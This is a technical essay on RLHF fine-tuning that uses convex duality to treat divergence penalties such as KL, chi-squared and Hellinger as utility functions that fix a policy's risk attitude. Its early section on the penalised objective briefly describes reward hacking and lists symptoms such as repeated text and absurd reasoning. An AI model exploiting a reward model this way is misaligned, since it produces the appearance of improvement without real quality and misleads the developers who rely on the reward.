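# How a divergence penalty sets the risk attitude of a fine-tuned policy

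## Fine-tuning with a penalty, divergences and attitudes to risk

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model responds to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. This can move the model far from its starting point, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance between the original model and the adjusted one. The distance is measured by a statistical divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive when they differ. Most training runs use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but researchers have also tried others, including chi-squared and Hellinger.

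Economists describe a person's attitude to gambles with a utility function, and convex duality turns the divergence penalty on a model into something that closely resembles one. If the resemblance holds, an engineer who chooses a divergence also chooses, perhaps without noticing, how much weight an unlikely large reward gets against a likely small one. Checking whether it holds requires some terms from both fields.

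### The objective

A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy because it generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual order of training. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches the model to predict the next token, supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate good responses written by people, and reinforcement learning comes last. The reference policy, π0, is the model just before reinforcement learning.

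Rewards come from people's judgements or from a mechanical check. In the first case, annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues take an example from the PRISM dataset, where the question was who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the annotator preferred this response. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give every response a score r(y). The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that y is preferred to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). This probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding 5 to every response's reward would not change it, and comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

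A newer method replaces the reward model with a program that checks the model's output. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". On a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known answer and gives a reward only if they match. The reward therefore has two possible values, whereas a reward model can output any number.

Either kind is a proxy reward, a measurement that may differ from what people want. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained on reward alone may drift until it exploits weaknesses of the reward model and stops improving in any real sense, which is reward hacking. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share the survey's title, lists what this looks like in practice: repeated text, sudden switches of language, floods of special characters, mathematical reasoning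 that is easy to follow and ends in an absurd answer. The usual remedy is to maximise

E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, D_f(π‖π0) is the divergence of the policy from the reference, and β is the penalty weight, a positive number in the same units as reward. The best policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response when β is close to zero, and stays close to π0 when β is very large.

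Researchers commonly treat prompts as independent, so the maximisation splits into a separate problem for each prompt and the prompt can be dropped from the notation. Adding a constant to all rewards raises every policy's score by that constant and doesn't change which policy is best, as Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also note in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. The zero of the reward scale can therefore be chosen arbitrarily.

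Papers write the penalty weight differently. It is τ in Liu and colleagues' survey and η in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which applies the general objective to verifiable rewards. Wu and colleagues write it as 1/η, so a large η in their paper means a weak penalty.

Lambert reports that most implementations still use KL as of 2026. It is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models.

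### Divergences and the α family

All the penalties at issue belong to one class. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and write x = π(y)/π0(y) for the likelihood ratio, the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies the probability of a response. The f-divergence is the average of f(x) over responses drawn from the reference:

D_f(π‖π0) = E_π0[f(π/π0)].

The function f assigns each response a penalty f(x), where x is the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. The penalty is zero if the probability has not changed, and the divergence is the average penalty under π0. Since x always averages to 1 under π0, the convexity of f guarantees that the divergence is never negative. For the same reason, adding any multiple of x − 1 to f does not change the divergence, so one paper may list x log x and another x log x − x + 1 for the same divergence.

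Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, work with a one-parameter family that contains the best-known cases:

f_α(x) = (x^α − 1 − α(x − 1)) / (α(α − 1)).

At α = 1 and α = 0 the formula gives 0/0, so we define the function by taking the limit as α approaches each value. The penalties at a few ratios show how the members of the family differ.

| α | Divergence | f_α(x) | Cost at x = 10 | Cost at x = 1/10 | Cost at x = 0 |
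|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chi-squared (halved) | (x − 1)²/2 | 40.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Reverse KL | x log x − x + 1 | 14.0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1/2 | Hellinger | 2(√x − 1)² | 9.4 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 0 | Forward KL | x − 1 − log x | 6.7 | 1.40 | infinite |

A large α heavily penalizes multiplying a response's probability but only lightly penalizes removing the response altogether. A small α does the opposite, and at α = 0 no finite reward can offset the penalty for complete removal. The four functions are almost the same near x = 1, where each has slope 0 and curvature 1. Belousov and Peters use this to show that when the penalty weight is large, and the policy therefore moves little, every smooth f-divergence acts like chi-squared up to a scale factor. The choice of divergence starts to matter only once training changes some probabilities a lot.

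Papers scale and number these divergences differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Wu and colleagues define chi-squared as (x − 1)², twice the function in the table, so the same β gives twice the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses the name α for its parameter, but its value equals 2α − 1, where α is the parameter used above. On that scale, Hellinger is at 0, the two KL divergences are at 1 and −1, and chi-squared is at 3.

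Papers name the two KL directions inconsistently, and a reader who misses the difference will get a conclusion backwards. KL(π‖π0) averages log(π/π0) over responses drawn from the policy, while KL(π0‖π) averages log(π0/π) over responses drawn from the reference. Most writers on language models, including Lambert and Wu et al., call KL(π‖π0) the reverse KL and KL(π0‖π) the forward KL. Belousov and Peters call KL(π‖π0) "KL" and use "reverse KL" for KL(π0‖π), which most language-model writers call forward KL. It is safer to identify the divergence by the distribution the average is taken over than by its name. If that distribution is the policy under training, the divergence is reverse KL in the language-model sense (α = 1).

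People also confuse two uses of divergences. A penalty divergence is a term in the objective that measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, while a matching divergence measures how far the policy is from a target distribution that training tries to reproduce.

Supervised fine-tuning is a clear case of matching, since Lambert shows that its loss is, up to a constant, the forward KL from the distribution of the training examples to the model. Reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty is also matching, though less obviously. Lambert shows that maximising its objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the policy and a target built from π0 and the reward. One training run can therefore have both a penalty divergence and a matching divergence. Reverse KL is often called "mode-seeking" because of how it behaves as a matching divergence, where it lets a model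 settle on one kind of good answer and neglect the rest.

### Utility, certainty equivalents and spreads

Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone receives 1 or 3, so the mean payoff is 2. Expected utility theory says that the person values this gamble by the average of u(1) and u(3), where u is an increasing utility function. The certainty equivalent of a random payoff X is the sure amount c that the person values equally, so u(c) = E[u(X)]. With logarithmic utility, the average is (log 1 + log 3)/2, about 0.55, so c = √3, about 1.73. This person would accept 0.27 less than the mean to avoid the gamble, and economists call this difference the risk premium.

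MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* defines a decision-maker as risk-averse if the certainty equivalent of every gamble is at most its mean, risk-seeking if it is always at least the mean, and risk-neutral if the two are always equal. These attitudes correspond exactly to concave, convex and linear utility functions, respectively.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, supplied the standard way to define which of two gambles with the same mean is riskier. The riskier gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the other, meaning that it adds noise whose average is zero whatever the original outcome was. The coin toss between 0 and 4 is a spread of the toss between 1 and 3. To get from the second toss to the first, we replace a payoff of 1 with 0 with probability 3/4 and with 4 otherwise, and replace a payoff of 3 with 4 with probability 3/4 and with 0 otherwise. Each replacement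 has the same mean as the payoff it replaces, and the result is 0 or 4 with equal probability.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that, for payoffs in a bounded range, one gamble is a spread of a second exactly when every risk-averse person weakly prefers the second. They also showed that variance gives a different ordering, because some risk-averse people can prefer the higher-variance gamble of two with the same mean.

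John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow introduced the coefficient −u″(x)/u′(x) in the 1960s to measure the strength of an attitude to risk. Dividing by u′ is necessary because multiplying u by a positive constant changes u″ without changing any choices. The coefficient is positive for a risk-averse person and negative for a risk-seeker. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* shows that the risk premium for a small gamble is roughly half the coefficient times the variance. It also gives Pratt's theorem that a larger coefficient at every payoff goes with a larger premium for every gamble.

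Three families of utility function recur in what follows. The coin toss between 1 and 3 has these certainty equivalents under some of their members:

| Utility u(x) | Family | Arrow–Pratt coefficient | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −e^(−x) | Exponential, concave | 1 | 1.57 |
| log x | Power (limiting case) | 1/x | 1.73 |
| x − x²/8 | Quadratic, concave | 1/(4 − x) | 1.76 |
| √x | Power | 1/(2x) | 1.87 |
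| x | Linear | 0 | 2.00 |
| x² | Quadratic, convex | −1/x | 2.24 |
| e^x | Exponential, convex | −1 | 2.43 |

The variance of this toss is 1, so the small-gamble rule predicts a premium of 0.5 for the concave exponential. The true premium is 0.43, so the rule is fairly accurate even though the gamble is not small. Widening the toss to 0 or 4 lowers the certainty equivalent from 1.57 to 0.67 under −e^(−x) and raises it from 2.43 to 3.33 under e^x.

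Exponential utility has a constant coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Adding a sure 10 to both payoffs raises the certainty equivalent by exactly 10, so the person's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much they already have. Under the concave power functions, the coefficient shrinks as payoffs grow, so the rich mind a given gamble less than the poor do. Under concave quadratic utility, the coefficient grows with payoffs. Quadratic utility also has a maximum. For example, x − x²/8 peaks at x = 4, and beyond that point more money would make the person worse off.

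Power and quadratic utilities both need a meaningful zero, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no such zero. Anyone who wants to interpret reward using a utility function has to address this problem.

### Three responses

A small example can carry the comparison between penalties and utilities. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability π0 | Reward r |
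|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 |

Response A is typical but useless, B is decent, and C is excellent, but the reference policy π0 produces C with probability only 0.01. Drawing a response from π0 is a gamble over rewards with mean 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.12.

An alternative policy, chosen by hand, has probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 and a mean reward of 0.40. Its likelihood ratios are about 0.89, 1.11 and 10, and its score depends almost entirely on how heavily each divergence penalises the last one. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.41 under chi-squared, 0.15 under reverse KL, 0.10 under Hellinger and 0.07 under forward KL, which leaves scores of −0.01, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.33. Staying at π0 incurs no penalty and scores 0.12 under all four. The shift towards C therefore improves on π0 under every divergence except chi-squared, where a smaller shift could still raise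 the score.

The best attainable score is at least 0.12, because the unchanged policy already scores that much. Each divergence therefore assigns the gamble a value at least as large as its mean, as a risk-seeker's certainty equivalent would be. If this value is in fact the certainty equivalent for some utility function determined by f, then choosing D_f amounts to choosing a risk attitude, and each value in the table above corresponds to one.

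After experiments on simple grid-world tasks, Belousov and Peters associated α below 0 with risk-averse behaviour and α above 1 with risk-seeking behaviour. Chi-squared has α = 2, which falls in their risk-seeking range, yet it is the only divergence under which the long shot on C was not worthwhile. The two findings concern different risks. In their experiments, the learner had only estimates of how good each action was, and with α above 1 it could cut a good action's probability to zero because of one pessimistic estimate and never recover. In the example, the rewards are certain, and only the policy's choice of response is random.

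## The penalised objective as a certainty equivalent

In the three-response example, both the best attainable score and the utility function whose certainty equivalent equals that score depend on the divergence. Reverse KL is the easiest case and needs only a few lines of algebra.

### Reverse KL and exponential utility

Under reverse KL, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π0) over responses drawn from the policy. Writing r as β log(e^(r/β)) and merging the two logarithms gives

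E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = −β E_π[log(π / (π0 e^(r/β)))].

The product π0 e^(r/β) is not a probability distribution, because it sums to Z = E_π0[e^(r/β)] instead of 1. Dividing it by Z produces a distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The policy now appears only in the second term. That term is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so the highest attainable score is

β log E_π0[exp(r/β)].

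Suppose someone with utility u(x) = e^(x/β) receives the reward of one response drawn at random from π0. Their certainty equivalent c satisfies e^(c/β) = E_π0[e^(r/β)]. Taking logarithms gives c = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)], which is also the highest attainable score.

With β = 1, the example has Z = 0.90 + 0.09e + 0.01e³ ≈ 1.346, so the best possible score is log Z ≈ 0.297. The policy chosen by hand in the previous section came close, with 0.25. The exponential risk-seeker values the gamble at 0.177 above its mean of 0.12. A smaller β makes the person more risk-seeking. The certainty equivalent is 2.54 at β = 0.1, close to the top reward of 3, and 0.129 at β = 10, barely above the mean.

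The same maximisation problem appears in statistics, where the prior distribution over a model's parameters takes the place of π0. Javeed, Kouri and Surowiec (2023), in *A Risk Management Perspective on Statistical Estimation and Generalized Variational Inference*, trace it to work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan in 1975.

### The dual for any f-divergence

Merging the logarithms works only for KL. The general argument starts from the one constraint that ties the responses together, namely that the likelihood ratios x = π/π0 must average to 1 under the reference. For any number λ, adding λ and subtracting λE_π0[x] therefore changes nothing:

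E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = λ + E_π0[x(r − λ) − βf(x)].

Suppose we now ignore the constraint and pick the best x ≥ 0 for each response separately. The convex conjugate f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0, so the largest value of x(r − λ) − βf(x) is βf*((r − λ)/β). Ignoring a constraint can only raise a maximum. For every policy and every λ, then,

E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) ≤ λ + β E_π0[f*((r − λ)/β)].

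Every λ gives a ceiling on the score, and the lowest ceiling is the most informative. The slope of the right-hand side in λ is 1 − E_π0[f*′((r − λ)/β)]. The derivative f*′(y) is the x that achieves the maximum in the definition of f*(y). At the lowest point the slope is zero, which means that the separately chosen ratios average to 1 after all. They therefore define a real policy, and that policy reaches the ceiling:

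max over π of E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = min over λ of λ + β E_π0[f*((r − λ)/β)].

The maximisation over all policies is now a minimisation over one number, the normalising constant λ. For reverse KL, f*(y) = e^y − 1, and the minimum is at λ = β log Z. The other terms then cancel, leaving the formula found earlier.

Belousov and Peters derived the same dual to compute policy updates in tasks with many successive states. They add a variable to keep probabilities from going negative, which is unnecessary here because the conjugate is restricted to x ≥ 0.

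*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that the best policy and λ are both unique if f is strictly convex and smooth for x > 0 and the reference gives every response nonzero probability. The same result implies that, for divergences where the slope of f approaches a finite limit as x grows, λ must exceed the highest reward minus β times that limit. The limit is 2 for Hellinger and 1 for forward KL. In the example, with β = 1, λ must therefore exceed 1 under Hellinger and 2 under forward KL, however improbable response C is.

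We can use the example to check the whole argument. The last column below comes from minimising over λ. The two columns before it come from substituting the resulting policy into the original objective, and their difference should match the last column.

| Divergence (β = 1) | λ | Expected reward | Penalty | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.120 | 0.286 | 0.083 | 0.203 |
| Reverse KL | 0.297 | 0.630 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
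| Hellinger | 1.260 | 1.843 | 1.166 | 0.677 |
| Forward KL | 2.015 | 2.015 | 1.015 | 1.001 |

They match, apart from rounding in the last digit for forward KL. The values vary widely between divergences. At the same penalty weight, one gamble with a mean of 0.12 is worth 0.203 under chi-squared and five times as much under forward KL.

λ also has a different meaning in three of the rows. Under chi-squared it is the mean reward of the reference policy, provided the penalty is strong enough that no response loses all its probability. Under reverse KL it is the optimal value itself, and under forward KL it is the mean reward of the fine-tuned policy.

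### Optimized certainty equivalents

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced a way of valuing gambles in 1986 that has the same form as this dual. They returned to it two decades later, when Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, used duality to connect it with f-divergences. For a random loss X and a convex loss function ℓ, the optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is

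min over m of m + E[ℓ(X − m)].

*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) explains the formula as a payment plan. A person who faces an uncertain loss X can pay an amount m now. The uncovered part, X − m, falls due later and costs ℓ(X − m). The OCE is the smallest total cost the person can achieve by choosing m. The paper requires ℓ(0) = 0 and ℓ(x) ≥ x, so that an uncovered loss costs at least its face value.

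Setting X = r, m = λ and ℓ(x) = βf*(x/β) turns the OCE into the dual of the penalised objective. This ℓ meets the requirements because f* never decreases and never falls below the line y, as Dommel and Pichler (2020) prove in *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence*. Setting x = 1 in the definition of the conjugate gives the second property, f*(y) ≥ y − f(1) = y. Javeed and colleagues prove the full identity in a more general setting, where a statistician chooses a distribution over parameters to maximise expected payoff minus a multiple of the divergence from a prior.

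Although the formulas match, Ben-Tal and Teboulle's is about losses, whereas a reward is a gain. A convex ℓ makes a loss of 10 more than twice as bad as a loss of 5, which is a risk-averse attitude. If X is a reward, the same convexity makes 10 more than twice as good as 5, so the attitude becomes risk-seeking even though the formula gives the same number.

Dommel and Pichler note that insurers read a risk measure of X as the premium for a policy that covers X. Suppose an insurer must pay out the reward of one random response from π0. With exponential preferences and β = 1, the insurer would charge 0.297, although the average payout is 0.12, because it wants to avoid occasional large payouts. For the developer, those large payouts are the excellent responses, and 0.297 is the best score that training can reach.

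Terminology can hide this reversal. Javeed and colleagues call their convex, increasing function a "risk-averse disutility function" but apply it to a payoff. By the definitions used here, anyone who values payoffs that way is risk-seeking.

Spread in reward across the reference's responses has value because fine-tuning can move probability towards the responses with higher reward. If every response earned 0.12, the best score would be 0.12 under every divergence. Blier-Wong and colleagues list aversion to mean-preserving spreads among the properties of every optimised certainty equivalent for losses. For rewards, it follows that if one reference policy's rewards are a mean-preserving spread of another's, the first policy's penalised optimum is at least as high under any f-divergence.

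Operations researchers have also studied this optimistic way of valuing gambles. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, consider a decision-maker who knows a distribution only from data and assumes that a helpful nature will shift it in the decision-maker's favour, subject to a divergence penalty. Their dual, a minimum over one constant, is the one derived above. They found that decisions made this way are always more sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution than decisions that maximise the average. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the same optimism underlies upper confidence bound algorithms, which reinforcement learning uses to try out options that might turn out well. The more common version in both literatures replaces the helpful nature with an adversary.

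How literally should one take the word "certainty equivalent"? A sure reward of c has an OCE of exactly c, so the optimal value is indeed the sure amount that counts for as much as the gamble. But it is not always the certainty equivalent of expected utility theory. To compare them, define

u(r) = λ + βf*((r − λ)/β),

with λ at its optimal value. The OCE is the average of this utility. The textbook certainty equivalent is the sure reward whose utility equals that average, and it is never larger, since u(r) ≥ r. In the example it is 0.297 under reverse KL, the same as the OCE. Under chi-squared it is 0.200, against an OCE of 0.203. The gap is far from small for the other two, with 0.438 against 0.677 under Hellinger and 0.257 against 1.001 under forward KL. So the textbook statement is exactly right for the penalty that most developers use, and for other penalties the certainty equivalent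 is of Ben-Tal and Teboulle's kind.

This kind of certainty equivalent suits rewards learned from comparisons because it needs no fixed zero. Utility depends only on r − λ, and the gamble determines λ. Adding 5 to every reward raises both λ and the optimal value by 5 and leaves the attitude to risk unchanged.

The unit of reward still matters. Multiplying all rewards by ten with β fixed is equivalent to dividing β by ten, and makes the attitude more risk-seeking. A developer can avoid this by limiting the divergence to a budget ε instead of penalising it. For that case, Dommel and Pichler's formula adds βε to the dual and minimises over both β and λ, so the data determine the penalty weight. Doubling every reward then doubles the value. In the example, a reverse KL budget of 0.333 gives β = 1 again and a value of 0.333 + 0.297 = 0.630. This equals the expected reward in the table above because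 the budget version doesn't subtract the penalty from the score.

### A dictionary from divergence to utility

For the α-divergences, Belousov and Peters give the conjugate as

f*(y) = ((1 + (α − 1)y)^(α/(α−1)) − 1)/α,

for values of y that keep the bracket 1 + (α − 1)y positive, with limits at α = 1 and α = 0. Differentiating u(r) = λ + βf*((r − λ)/β) once gives (1 + (α − 1)y)^(1/(α−1)), where y = (r − λ)/β. Differentiating again lowers the exponent by one and brings out a factor 1/β. The ratio of the two derivatives is therefore

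u″/u′ = 1/(β + (α − 1)(r − λ)).

This is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient with its sign reversed, so it measures the strength of risk-seeking. At r = λ it equals 1/β for every α, so only the penalty weight β affects it there. As reward rises, the coefficient falls when α is above 1, stays constant for reverse KL, and rises when α is below 1.

| Penalty | f*(y) | Utility family | Strength of risk-seeking | As reward rises |
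|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, α = 2 | ((1 + y)² − 1)/2 if y ≥ −1, otherwise −1/2 | Quadratic, then flat | 1/(β + r − λ) | Weakens |
| Reverse KL, α = 1 | e^y − 1 | Exponential | 1/β | Stays constant |
| Hellinger, α = 1/2 | 2y/(2 − y), for y < 2 | Reciprocal | 1/(β − (r − λ)/2) | Strengthens |
| Forward KL, α = 0 | −log(1 − y), for y < 1 | Logarithmic | 1/(β − (r − λ)) | Strengthens |
| Cap on the likelihood ratio, x ≤ k | k·max(y, 0) | Two straight lines | Zero except at r = λ | Neutral on each side of λ |

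Nau, Jose and Winkler (2009), in *Duality Between Maximization of Expected Utility and Minimization of Relative Entropy*, derive the same pairs from a betting problem. A risk-averse bettor with beliefs p trades with a market whose prices imply different probabilities q. The most expected utility the bettor can gain, net of the cost of the bets, equals a divergence between p and q. Exponential utility gives KL(q‖p), logarithmic utility gives KL(p‖q), and quadratic utility gives half of chi-squared. These are the penalties in the table when p = π0 and q = π.

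Their utilities are concave, as risk aversion requires, and f*(y) = −u(−y) converts one of them into a conjugate from the table. This flips the graph left to right and upside down, so it swaps gains with losses. In their family, risk tolerance, the reciprocal of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, is linear in wealth, so the denominator β + (α − 1)(r − λ) is linear in reward.

In the example, the strength of risk-seeking varies widely between divergences. At response A, with reward 0, its coefficient is 1.14 under chi-squared, 1 under reverse KL, 0.61 under Hellinger and 0.33 under forward KL. At response C, with reward 3, the order is reversed, and the coefficients are 0.26, 1, 7.7 and 66 respectively.

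Rising risk-seeking can make the optimal value depend very little on how unlikely a prize is. Suppose the reference probability of C falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, and A's rises to match. The mean reward drops to 0.090. The optimal value falls from 0.203 to 0.131 under chi-squared and from 0.297 to 0.144 under reverse KL, both close to their values without C. Under Hellinger it is still 0.396. Under forward KL it is 0.938, hardly less than before, although removing C would reduce it to 0.170.

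The last row of the table is a different sort of penalty. The developer forbids any policy that multiplies a response's probability by more than k, and charges nothing for policies within that limit. The corresponding f is zero up to k and infinite beyond it, and β drops out of the result. The dual is

min over λ of λ + k E_π0[max(r − λ, 0)].

With k = 1/(1 − p), this is Expected Shortfall at level p, which Blier-Wong and colleagues include among their main examples of an OCE. Banks use it to measure the average loss in the worst 1 − p share of cases. With rewards in place of losses, it is the average reward of the best 1/k share of the reference's responses. In the example, a cap of 10 selects the best tenth, which consists of B and C and has an average reward of (0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 3)/0.10 = 1.2. This objective is risk-neutral among rewards above the cut-off, and differences among rewards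 below the cut-off have no effect on it.

The dictionary also works in reverse, because the conjugate of f* is f. Javeed and colleagues recommend starting from the utility because, they argue, people find it easier to think about than a divergence. For example, a constant risk attitude requires v″/v′ to be constant, which gives an exponential utility, and its conjugate gives KL. Their advice seems sensible for fine-tuning too, since a developer can think about how much more a reward of 3 should count than a reward of 1, but few people have intuitions about α.

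### Large penalty weights and skewness

When β is large, (r − λ)/β is small and the utility is nearly straight. For the α family, the conjugate near zero is

f*(y) ≈ y + y²/2 + (2 − α)y³/6.

Putting this into the dual gives terms in the average of (r − λ)² and (r − λ)³. The best λ lies close to the mean, and replacing it with the mean affects only terms of order 1/β³. The result is

optimal value ≈ mean + variance/(2β) + (2 − α) × (third central moment)/(6β²),

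where all three moments are those of reward under π0. The third central moment is the average of (r − mean)³. It is positive when a distribution has a long tail of high values and negative when it has a long tail of low ones, a property called skewness.

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) gives the corresponding expansion for a pessimistic decision-maker, in which the variance term has a minus sign. The variance term contains f″(1), and the paper reports that skewness enters at the next order. Since every member of the α family has f″(1) = 1, they all have the same variance term. Smooth divergences on this common scale therefore differ first in their response to skewness. Doubling the chi-squared function, as some papers do, halves its variance term at the same β. Someone comparing two penalties at equal β can easily mistake this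 difference in scale for a difference between the divergences themselves.

In the example, the variance is 0.166 and the third central moment is 0.299, a strong positive skew that comes mostly from C. At β = 10, the exact optimal values are 0.1283 for chi-squared, 0.1288 for reverse KL, 0.1291 for Hellinger and 0.1295 for forward KL. The order is the same as at β = 1, but the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 0.8 to about 0.001.

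The chi-squared penalty has 2 − α = 0, so it does not respond to skewness. Its formula, mean + variance/(2β), is exact as long as no response loses all its probability, which in the example requires β of at least 0.12. For a weaker penalty, the formula's value is too high. At β = 0.02 it gives 4.26, which is impossible because the highest reward is 3. The full conjugate avoids this error because it is flat below y = −1.

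The approximation is much less reliable at β = 1 for small α. For forward KL it gives 0.30, while the true value is 1.001. It also requires f to be smooth at x = 1. Total variation, with f(x) = |x − 1|, has a corner there, and Javeed and colleagues show that its conjugate is linear on an interval around zero. In the example, each unit of probability moved from A to C raises the expected reward by 3 and the total variation penalty by 2β. The best policy for any β above 1.5 is therefore the reference, and the optimal value is the mean, 0.12, regardless of spread.

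Verifiable rewards give skewness a practical meaning. If a response earns 1 when it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the reference is correct with probability q, the third central moment is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q). It is positive for problems that the reference usually gets wrong and negative for those it usually gets right. The ranking of the divergences should therefore depend on the difficulty of the problem, and exact calculation at β = 1 confirms it:

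| Reference's success rate | Variance | Chi-squared | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.184 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.945 | 0.935 | 0.929 |

Forward KL gives the highest value on the hard problem, and chi-squared gives the lowest. The order reverses on the easy problem, although the variance is the same.

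## How each divergence redistributes probability over responses

The dual gives the best score each penalty allows. To see which responses gain probability and which lose it, we need the optimal policy, which takes only a few more steps to derive.

### The optimal likelihood ratio

For a given λ, the dual chooses the likelihood ratio x of each response separately, by maximising x(r − λ) − βf(x) over x ≥ 0. At a maximum with x above zero the slope vanishes, so βf′(x) = r − λ. In the α family, f′(x) = (x^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1), and solving for x gives

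π(y)/π0(y) = [1 + (α − 1)(r − λ)/β]_+^(1/(α − 1)).

The subscript + means that a negative bracket counts as zero. λ takes whatever value makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the four main penalties, with reverse KL as the limit at α = 1, the ratios are:

| Penalty | Optimal ratio π/π0 | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, α = 2 | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if this is negative | Linear, then zero |
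| Reverse KL, α = 1 | e^((r − λ)/β) | Exponential |
| Hellinger, α = 1/2 | 4β²/(2β + λ − r)² | Inverse square |
| Forward KL, α = 0 | β/(β + λ − r) | Inverse |

An extra unit of reward adds 1/β to the ratio under chi-squared and multiplies it by e^(1/β) under reverse KL. Under Hellinger and forward KL, the ratio grows without limit as the reward approaches a finite ceiling, which is λ + 2β for Hellinger and λ + β for forward KL. The objective therefore has no finite optimum under either of these two penalties when rewards are unbounded.

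Each ratio equals 1 at r = λ, so responses with rewards above λ gain probability and those with rewards below λ lose some. The ratio is the slope of the utility function u(r) defined in the previous section. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies the probability of each response by the marginal utility of its reward.

Only α above 1 can remove a response altogether. This may seem odd, because the cost of complete removal is finite under reverse KL too. What matters is the slope of f at zero. Under reverse KL the slope is infinitely steep there, so restoring a tiny amount of probability to a removed response always saves more penalty than it costs in reward. For α above 1 the slope at zero is finite, and any response with a reward below λ − β/(α − 1) loses everything. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, handle this with an extra multiplier for each action,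 which is zero whenever the action keeps some probability. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use the clipped formula and mention such zeros as an important reason for choosing an α-divergence. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, and they call KL(π‖π0) the "forward" KL.)

Wu and colleagues' closed-form result requires every response to keep some probability, which excludes plain chi-squared. It allows the mixture x log x + (x − 1)², whose slope at zero is infinite because of the KL term. For large ratios the chi-squared term dominates, so the mixture still discourages large increases in probability.

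The value of λ determines which responses gain probability. When no response loses all its probability, λ is above the reference policy's mean reward for α below 2, equal to it at α = 2, and below it for larger α. This follows from the curvature of the ratio, which is convex in reward for α below 2. In the running example with β = 1 and α = 1.5, λ is 0.162 and the mean is 0.12, so the dividing line cannot be at α = 1, where Belousov and Peters put it.

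Some papers move the normalisation outside the function. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the optimal policy as π0 times the inverse of f′ at r/β, divided by a constant that makes the total 1. This is correct for reverse KL, since e^((r − λ)/β) factors into e^(r/β) and a constant. For chi-squared it gives probabilities of 0.804, 0.161 and 0.036 in the running example, close to the true optimum. A constant shift in reward cannot change which policy is best, but adding 5 to every reward changes these probabilities to 0.882, 0.103 and 0.015. For forward KL the formula fails because it divides by 1 − r, which is zero for response B and negative for C.

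For α other than 1, we can correctly move the normalisation outside the bracket by replacing β with b = β − (α − 1)λ, because 1 + (α − 1)(r − λ)/β is proportional to 1 + (α − 1)r/b. Wang, So and colleagues (2021) write their optimal policy this way in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, with costs in place of rewards. However, b depends on λ. In the running example, b is 0.88 under chi-squared and 3.015 under forward KL, though β is 1 for both.

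### The running example solved

With β = 1 and the values of λ from the previous section, the formulas give these policies:

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Ratio for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.792 | 0.169 | 0.039 | 3.9 |
| Reverse KL | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 14.9 |
| Hellinger | 0.339 | 0.070 | 0.591 | 59 |
| Forward KL | 0.298 | 0.045 | 0.657 | 66 |

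Chi-squared and reverse KL can be checked by hand. For chi-squared, λ is the mean reward, 0.12, so the three ratios are 0.88, 1.88 and 3.88, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives the row above. For reverse KL, the new probabilities are 0.90, 0.09e and 0.01e³, each divided by their sum, 1.346. Hellinger and forward KL require a numerical search for λ.

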